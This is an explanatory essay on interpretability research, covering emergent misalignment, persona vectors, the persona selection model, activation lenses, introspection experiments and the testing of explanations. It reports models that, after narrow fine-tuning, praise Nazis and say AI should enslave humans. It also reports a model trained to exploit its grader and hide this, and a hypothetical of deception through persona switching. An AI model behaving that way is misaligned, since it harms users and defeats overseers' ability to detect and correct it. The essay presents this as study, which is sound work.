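One argument for continuing with the older aim is that the most important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. A researcher made this argument in the discussion beneath the DeepMind essay, adding that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Someone who considered only plans that would produce results within ten years might never have started. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements with a clear purpose. A long-standing critic of interpretability wrote that the failure of the ambitious programme had been entirely foreseeable.

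*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to how the pragmatic approach measures success. Looking inside a model takes more resources than looking only at its outputs, yet the approach compares both kinds of method on the same task. The paper argues that researchers therefore keep the methods that score well, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. The DeepMind team answers that a task can itself test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. This answers the objection for questions that somebody has already thought to ask, but it is less helpful for a discovery like the five circles, which had no use when Nanda and colleagues made it.

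### Impossible or slow

Neither laboratory's decision shows that a complete explanation is impossible, because a team that needs results in eighteen months will drop a thirty-year project as readily as an impossible one. The DeepMind team writes that it "can't rule out" success at more ambitious goals with time and investment, and it does not ask others to stop pursuing them.

The reasons behind the decisions are better evidence, but they mostly concern particular methods. The persistent errors of sparse autoencoders show that this way of decomposing a network leaves out something important. If Cammarata is right, the mistake was to assume that a list of features lies behind a network's neurons, and the autoencoders' failure is little evidence about whether networks can be understood. If he is wrong and superposition is common, researchers still have no tool that undoes it accurately.

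The number of active neurons is harder to dismiss, because counting them does not require judging what each neuron means. If the largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, a person could not follow the full explanation even if every neuron were perfectly labelled. Researchers would have to find groups of neurons that work together and describe each group as a unit, as Nanda and colleagues did when they replaced 512 neurons with five circles.

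Some of what a language model contains cannot be described briefly, whatever tools researchers have. A model that can name the birthplaces of ten thousand people has to store ten thousand facts, and no formula will generate them. But the model could use the same method to look up every birthplace, and a short description of that method would explain a great deal. A complete explanation of a language model might therefore consist of a fairly small number of methods and an enormous table of facts.

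Nobody knows how many different methods trained networks use. Cammarata observed that neurons grow by recursive generalisation, which would keep the number small if it holds in most models. But Zhong and colleagues found a variety of methods in networks that only do addition, which suggests the number could be large. The formula for modular addition reproduced everything its network could do, and researchers are far from explaining any large language model that completely. They could at least track their progress by regularly measuring how much of a model's performance their explanations can reproduce.

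## Explaining behaviour by thoughts, goals and character

Someone playing chess against a computer can plan ahead without knowing anything about its program or chips. They assume it wants to win and knows the rules, work out what a good player would do in its position, and prepare for that move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what such an agent should believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. The alternatives are the physical stance, which means predicting from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which means predicting from what a thing is for, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set.

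Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything. In one of Dennett's examples, a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Taking the stance is pointless here, because we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move. With the chess computer, the stance gives predictions that nobody could in practice work out from the circuits. Dennett held that if we can predict a system's behaviour reliably and in detail this way, it really has beliefs.

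Fodor required more of a belief, which he thought was a particular state inside the believer that represents something and causes behaviour. Another of Dennett's examples shows how the two views can disagree. A programmer criticised a rival's chess program by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was true and would help an opponent, but no line of the program mentioned getting the queen out early. The habit came from many rules about other things, so an engineer who tried to delete the belief would not find it.

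The statement that a chatbot flatters people because it wants approval can also mean two things. It may summarise past behaviour and help us predict more of it, and successful predictions are enough to support that reading. Or it may mean that something inside the network represents approval and causes the flattery. To support that, researchers have to change the network's activations and see how its behaviour changes. They have now done this for something like character.

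### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The work began with an accidental finding, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on new examples. Each of the 6,000 examples was a request for programming help, answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. Outside programming, it also began to give illegal advice, praise Nazi ideology and say that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means harmful in ways the developers did not intend.

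They measured the effect by repeatedly asking the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and having another model score the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so the cause was not just further training on code. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests did not have this effect either. The most informative comparison kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a security class, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intention behind the answers as well as to their content.

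A later experiment used number sequences instead of code. Researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue thousands of sequences, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results with the instruction removed. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when questions were formatted like the training examples. Fine-tuning on sequences from a model that had not been told to be evil had almost no effect.

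### Directions that correspond to a character

It is natural to say that the fine-tuned model "became malicious", but so far this only describes the model from the intentional stance. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to look for an internal cause. They found that fine-tuning on insecure code had strengthened a feature that was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the model's activations made misaligned answers more common, and subtracting it made them rarer. Runjin Chen and colleagues found similar directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up.

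These studies leave open whether fine-tuning creates the character or uses one that already existed. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a character in an open model with 14 billion weights before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The differences in four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, had a few directions largely in common.

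Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If an activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the first coordinate, removing it leaves (0, 4). Removing the directions reduced the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had received no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

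The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left it nothing to generalise, so the drop to zero is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The increase after adding the directions does not have this problem and shows that they can cause misalignment. Nadaf also could not reproduce the most informative comparison from the original research. In this smaller model, fine-tuning on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% when the same code was framed as educational.

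### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, built a general theory on results like these in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, developers train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. To predict what a character in a story or a person in an online argument will say next, the model has to represent their knowledge, goals and personality. Marks and colleagues propose that the model learns to simulate many such characters, or personas. Post-training, which turns the model into a chatbot, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to the theory, the Assistant's traits explain most of what a chatbot does.

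According to the theory, what a model learns from an example depends on what sort of character would have given that answer. Suppose the model's odds that the Assistant is malicious are 1 to 99 before fine-tuning, and that malicious programmers write insecure code ten times as often as honest ones. One insecure answer changes the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A second brings the probability to about 50% and a third to 91%. But if the user asked for insecure code, honest and malicious programmers would both write it, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. This would explain why the wording of the request made such a difference in Betley and colleagues' experiments. Marks and colleagues think it is probably too simple to treat all fine-tuning as this kind of updating, but they use the same reasoning.

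The theory also explains why a model that researchers fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 1870s and 1880s. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. The theory implies that developers who want a chatbot to keep its instructions secret should train it to say that it can't reveal them. Training it to say that it has no instructions would be training it to lie, and the theory predicts that this would make the Assistant more dishonest in general.

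An intervention on the Assistant itself gives some further support. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters, and a similar direction exists before post-training. According to *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones*, keeping the activations from moving too far from the Assistant's end of this direction reduced harmful replies from 83% to 41% in one model and from 65% to 33% in another. The models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

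Behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against the theory. Marks and colleagues discuss several possible examples, including models that are good at advanced mathematics but say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and some strings of gibberish that make models answer harmful requests. They attribute such cases to the network's limited ability to portray the character, much as a novelist who is bad at chemistry will write a chemist who makes mistakes. This explanation is reasonable in each case, but the theory is hard to refute if it can explain any strange behaviour this way.

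Goals that belong to no character would be a more serious problem. In one test by Marks and colleagues, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, and stops just before giving the result. When asked to continue the user's text, the model assigned a probability of 88% to the result that led to the task it likes and 1% to the other. Before post-training, the model typically gave both about 50%. So the Assistant's preferences influenced text that it was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, ranging from the Assistant's traits leaking into other characters to the network having acquired preferences of its own, but they don't think the evidence shows which explanation is correct.

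They also describe how a chatbot could deceive people even if none of its characters did. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when asked about the Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth, so an investigator who examined only the characters would not detect the deception.

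Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is only a matter of selecting a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a model playing Darwin will assert things Darwin believed that are now known to be false, while its activations still mark them as false. Emergent misalignment changed these internal markers of truth much more than role-playing did, even with the same amount of training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. The fine-tuned models gave more extreme answers when filling in questionnaires as various characters, and were less consistent when repeating the same role. Selection and damage could both occur, but a model that had only switched characters should still be able to play the others well.

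### Turning activations into words

A character is a lasting disposition. To explain a single answer, we also want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Several new methods translate activations into words, including the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

For every token it reads, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights turns this list into a score for each token that could come next. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to the lists in earlier layers. This often produces nonsense, because earlier layers may use the numbers differently. The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier list into the form used by the last layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation is

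scores = W J h,

where h is the list at the chosen layer, W is the fixed table and J is a matrix that does the translation.

To find J, the researchers measure how a tiny change in each number in h would change the final lists for the current token and all later ones, then average the results over a thousand texts. Suppose raising one number by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, so the average is 2, and if that number is 4, it adds 8 to the score for "spider". Because of the averaging, a high score means the activation tends to make the model say the word at some point, even if not right away.

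When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this information, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" components and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in a smaller model.

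Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out how many legs it has. This is evidence against the possibility that the animal swap worked only because the direction for "ant" contains a little of the direction for "6".

Another experiment shows why a lens reading can mislead without a swap to test it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" during all of these tasks, although only some of them depended on it.

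The lens can also miss information that the model is using. A model can break lines of text at the right length while the lens shows no numbers, which appear only if someone asks how long the line is. The lens captures at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, so an empty reading is hard to interpret. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the lens on models trained to go along with false statements, because their answers could not show whether they accepted the statements or were just complying. The readings contained no words related to falsehood. This is some evidence that the models accepted the statements, but they could also have represented the falsehood in a form that the lens cannot read.

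Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top words even when the question was 17 times 23, and never appeared for a normal version of the model. Gurnee and colleagues already knew the hidden goal, so they knew which words to count. Finding an unknown goal in a list that also contains "chat", "bot" and "prompt" would be harder.

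Outside researchers have had mixed results with the J-lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in one small model from 2019 and at 22 of 23 in another. These models are tiny by present standards, so the result may not apply to large ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the texts add a lot of noise to the average, and developed a version of the lens that mostly discards them. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens shows which quantities a model is working with but not how it computes them, which better averaging won't change. Finding "spider", for example, does not explain how the model got from webs to spiders.

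### Asking a model what it notices

Asking models about their thoughts would be a much easier way to study them if the answers were reliable. Models are trained on many descriptions of people examining their own minds, so they can produce convincing descriptions of their own thoughts whether or not those descriptions are true. To have something to check the answers against, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a known "thought" into the model. For example, he recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on ordinary text. In another conversation, he told the model that he might insert a thought, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

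Lindsey requires the model's answer to be correct, to depend on the inserted state, and not to be inferred from the model's own earlier output. The model must also register that it has the thought, not just produce the word. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Lindsey admits that he has no direct evidence that the models register having the thought, and that further details in their answers, such as how the thought felt, may be made up.

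Detecting a disturbance is different from identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer, one model reported an injection in 53.9% of trials with one, and never in 30 trials without one. But it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had inserted. If the model had partial access to the concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to it.

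Injections also make models more likely to agree with odd suggestions. At one of the better settings, the same model agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either suggestion, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real.

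Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a circuit that fits this conclusion. In Google's Gemma 3, one group of features makes the model answer "no" by default when asked whether it detects a thought. Features in earlier layers respond to many different kinds of disturbance and switch this group off. Before post-training, the circuit is absent, and the model claims to detect a thought about 42% of the time when there isn't one. The model could detect far more than it reported. When the researchers removed a direction that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

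Researchers still disagree about whether models have any access to the content of an injected concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) stops the injection before the model answers, so that the injected concept cannot directly make the model output its name. Lederman and Mahowald mention this work as evidence that detection depends on the concept, but object that its design does not clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to say it. In their own experiments, models named the concept correctly much less often when the injection stopped early. For now, researchers have to treat a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour as a hypothesis and check it by other means.

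### What a test score measures

Claims about a model's honesty, opinions or intelligence usually start from a test score. The test must be valid, meaning that it measures the trait it is named for, or there is nothing to explain. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, are better at ranking models than at measuring them. In 2019, for example, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new set of test images for ImageNet by following the original procedure. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed.

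Even a ranking of models can reflect something other than the ability the test is named for. In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt compared models on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing, but this advantage largely disappeared once the researchers gave every model the same additional training on the relevant kind of question. The newer models had apparently scored higher mostly because their developers had already included more of this training.

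Attempts to measure models' opinions have failed more clearly. Researchers had given language models questionnaires written for people and concluded from the answers that the models shared the views of particular social groups. In 2023 Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put questions from a United States census survey to 43 models. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers shuffled the answers to cancel this out, the responses were close to random, so a model seemed most similar to whichever group's answers were most evenly spread. The questionnaire worked for people, but in these models it mainly measured a tendency to choose answers by their letter. Later chatbots may have more stable preferences, but a questionnaire can show this only if their answers stay the same when the options are reordered.

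Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure, because the rate depends on the questions and the answer format. The rate for GPT-4o was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected but, as Nadaf notes, 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. Asking for answers as computer code raised the rate. The fine-tuned model differs from the original in every version of the test, but no single percentage measures how misaligned it is.

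### Whether human terms fit

Some critics think the vocabulary itself is the problem, and that better tests won't help. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that we should be careful about saying that a language model "knows" or "believes" things. He did not think a model knows where Burundi is just because it gives "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". We learned to use these words for creatures that have one body and one life and act in a shared world. A language model can play many characters at once, and before post-training it has no settled point of view. If we call it afraid or ambitious, we may wrongly expect it to behave like a frightened or ambitious person.

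The usual reply is that a science should keep a term if it is useful. Physicists kept "force" and dropped "aether", though both words once came with misleading pictures. "The model is thinking of a spider" correctly predicted that a swap would turn 8 into 6. "The Assistant has become malicious" predicted that harmful medical advice would have broad effects like those of insecure code, which has held up widely. It also predicted that making the request innocent would prevent these effects, which failed in Nadaf's smaller model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) goes further and argues that the methods clinical psychologists use to study emotion in people are the right ones for language models. It found that information about emotions is as easy to read from a model's activations before post-training as after it. That supports the persona selection model, but a language model can represent an emotion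 in a story without being in that state itself.

This reply justifies particular terms for particular purposes, and some will fail. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model called the passage's language French but went on writing in Spanish, so it is hard to say what it believed about the passage. "Believes" normally covers both what someone reports and what guides their actions, and here the two differed. Similarly, people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain, say they cannot see an object but can often guess where it is. Psychologists responded by distinguishing kinds of seeing that ordinary language does not separate, and researchers may have to do the same with "belief" in language models.

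## How an explanation is tested

A false explanation can pass many tests if none of them was likely to expose it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Asking whether an explanation of a network sounds right is not a severe test, because people can tell a plausible story about almost any list of activations. Researchers have more demanding tests, but each can mislead.

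### Removing and replacing parts

The simplest way to test a claim about one part of a network is to remove that part, which researchers call ablation. The imaginary network gives the label "cat" when three times its ear activation plus its sofa activation is above 2. Setting the ear unit to 0 makes the label disappear, just as covering the cat's ears would. If the label had stayed, that would have been evidence against the claim that the ear unit is responsible for it.

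But a part can matter without doing what people say it does. Suppose the network has an extra unit whose activation is 5 for every photograph, and the last unit adds this 5 and requires a total above 7. The network gives the same labels as before. The extra unit carries no information about the photograph, but setting it to 0 removes every "cat" label, because the ears and the sofa contribute at most 4. A researcher might therefore mistake it for a cat detector. To avoid this mistake, researchers often replace an activation with its average over many inputs instead of 0. The extra unit's average is 5, so replacing its activation changes nothing. If the ear unit's average is 0.2, the total for the cat on the sofa becomes 0.6 + 1 + 5 = 6.6, which is below 7, so the label still disappears.

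Ablation can also miss parts that matter. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. An attention layer consists of several "heads", each moving its own information between words. They found a few heads that copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over. Researchers now call this the hydra effect.

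Activation patching tests what information a part of a model carries, using the same kind of swap as causal abstraction. Suppose a model scores "Paris" 4 points above "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", and 4 points below "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in". If copying one activation from the first run into the second puts "Paris" 2 points ahead, the patch has moved the score difference by 6 of the 8 points between the runs, or 75%. If the scores had not moved, the model would probably not be using that activation to identify the landmark.

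In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to look for where language models store facts, and the results pointed to certain middle layers. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues edited the weights of different layers to change facts, and found that the patching results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. A layer can be important for recalling a fact without being the best place to change it, so patching had not tested the stronger claim that the fact is stored there. Patching can also switch on a connection that the network does not normally use, as with the false gender feature described earlier. Some researchers reply that a patch is still useful if it reliably predicts and controls the output, but that doesn't make it a correct account of the mechanism.

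To test a whole circuit, researchers can remove everything outside it. Wang and colleagues' circuit had 26 heads and kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes three criteria that Wang and colleagues used. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model on its own. It is complete if the two still behave alike after researchers remove the same parts from both. A circuit without the backup heads fails this test, because removing the name-copying heads would ruin the circuit but hardly affect the model. A circuit is minimal if every part makes a difference in at least some conditions. Adding parts tends to make a circuit more complete but less minimal.

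Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, proposed a stricter test in 2022 called causal scrubbing. If the ear unit registers only whether an animal has pointed ears, its activation for one cat should be interchangeable with its activation for any other animal with pointed ears. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that an explanation allows, at random and throughout the network, and measures how well the network still does its task. If performance collapses, the explanation has left out something important. Redwood tested a popular account of how a small language model continues repeated phrases. The simplest version of the account preserved well under half of the mechanism's benefit to the model, and the researchers had to refine it.

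Explanations that convey very little can pass causal scrubbing. Someone who claims that every detail of the input matters to every unit allows no replacements, so the network's performance cannot drop. The test also checks only which inputs a part responds to in the same way. If every animal with pointed ears in the photographs also has visible whiskers, "it registers ears" and "it registers whiskers" allow the same replacements, and both will pass.

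### Controls with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures. A scan covers thousands of places, and with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, 10,000 places will produce about 500 false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks have similar problems. A researcher can check a method for them by applying it to a network that has learned nothing.

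*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested pictures that are supposed to highlight the pixels that mattered to a network's answer. The simplest saliency map shows each pixel's gradient, which is how much the score for the answer would change if the pixel changed slightly. A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, which makes the picture cleaner. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This gradually destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's answers should change too. The plain gradient maps did change, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly did, even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture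 without using a network.

People could not reliably judge by eye whether a map depended on what the network had learned. With two other methods, the shape of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised much of the network, although the randomisation changed which pixels the maps marked as counting for or against the answer. As a second control, they used networks trained on shuffled labels. They point out that if a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

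Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. If an image contains only a handwritten digit on a plain background, a correct map highlights the digit, and a map of an untrained network may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. They put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever object belonged to a certain list. For the trained network, the guided backpropagation map highlighted the espresso, the object on the list. For an untrained network, it highlighted both photographs. So the method depends on the network. Yona and Greenfeld still suspect that the control is too weak to show which methods are better. A map that passes it depends on the network in some way, but may still highlight the wrong pixels.

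In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as combinations of a few features. They took the open Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made copies whose random weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones. They trained autoencoders on both the trained models and the copies, with 64 times as many features as the layer had activations. For each autoencoder, another language model wrote descriptions of 100 features, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted words had really activated each feature.

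The descriptions often worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. Accuracy dropped to roughly that of guessing only when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. An earlier study had found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer models, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models.

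The random and trained models had different kinds of features. In the random models, a typical feature responded to a single word, such as "tasks" or "papers". Such a feature is easy to describe, but a model can have it without learning anything, because every word has its own code from the start. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features also had accurate descriptions. The paper was originally called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title emphasizes the scores, and Heap and colleagues do not deny that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

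In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made the autoencoder partly random. Training normally chooses each feature's direction in the space of activations. They gave every feature a random direction and let training turn it by at most 37 degrees. Descriptions of these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. On a test of editing facts, the partly random autoencoder scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. In this test, researchers replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and the model should then say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French.

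However, a limit of 37 degrees still allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions fixed, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. Training the directions therefore helps, but an autoencoder can get a high score without having found the model's real features. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general.

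*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical test that works with almost any method. Researchers apply the method to the trained network and to B random copies, and count the number of copies, k, that score at least as well as the trained network. They then calculate

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

If training made no difference, the p-value would be 5% or less at most one time in twenty. When none of 20 copies matches the trained network, the p-value is 1/21, just below 5%.

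The paper applied this test to probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Probes told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance in every layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. But they did not do significantly better in any layer than they did in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A probe can learn that the code for "awful" goes with bad reviews, whatever the network does with the word afterwards.

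The result depends on what researchers randomise. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations. Before the first layer, the codes for the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers kept more of it. Comparing the trained layers with random ones therefore shows what those layers contribute, whereas comparing them with guesses would also count the information already in the codes.

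### More than one explanation can pass

Even when a network contains a mechanism to find, several explanations may fit its behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is on. A circuit containing either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two are equally small and both leave out half of the mechanism. Switching on one unit when the input is 0 reveals the omission, because the output becomes 1 and a circuit without that unit cannot predict this. In a large network, though, some backup routes may operate only for certain inputs, and researchers would not know where to intervene.

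Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass common tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, had learned to detect when exactly one input was 1. They tried every possible circuit in it and found 85 that could do the task alone. They then looked for ways to interpret every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched the algorithms' steps perfectly when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

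When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of their networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

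Some of these explanations conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if any activation above 0 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Both descriptions fit the activations, but the best description is that the unit adds, which the search did not allow. Many of the 85 circuits would probably also fail if researchers intervened on the units those circuits leave out. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on the tests it used, but weaker evidence that no test could do better.

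Méloux and colleagues leave open whether there has to be a single right explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Two explanations of a network, however, may agree on every tested input but disagree about new ones. In their earlier paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique true explanation. They could be right even if the tests used so far cannot identify that explanation.

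### Systems whose workings are known

A researcher can also test a method on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors running three video games, and removed each transistor in turn to see whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting.

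Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors perform basic operations, such as adding digits, and aren't specific to any game, but a neuroscientist who found the same result in a brain might conclude that some cells were dedicated to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and patterns that reflected the chip's clock. Even with perfect recordings, their methods did not reveal how the chip processes information, which any engineer who knows the design can explain. A method that fails on a chip might still work on a neural network. But the experiment shows that complete data and complete access, which researchers also have for neural networks, are not enough to understand a system.

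Compiled networks are a closer comparison. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a tool that translates a short human-written program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can apply a method to the transformer and compare the result with the program. If the method points to parts the program doesn't use, or misses parts it does, the method is faulty. However, compiled networks are unnaturally tidy, so a method that works on them may not work on trained ones. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues produced more realistic examples by training transformers to perform known steps in chosen places.

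Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations. They chose 3,200 feature directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each set of activations. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct number to use at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, though these designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found mainly the most common features, which is a serious weakness if rare features are the ones that matter for safety. The test assumes that real activations are sums of features, which is the superposition hypothesis that Cammarata disputes. If he is right, success on the artificial data would not show that autoencoders work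 on real networks, but the poor results count against the method either way, because the data was designed to suit it.

### Proofs and estimates

A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how much an explanation helps. Jason Gross and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers use their explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. The better the explanation, the shorter the proof can be for a given guarantee. They tried this on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Checking all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs is a valid proof that requires no understanding of the network.

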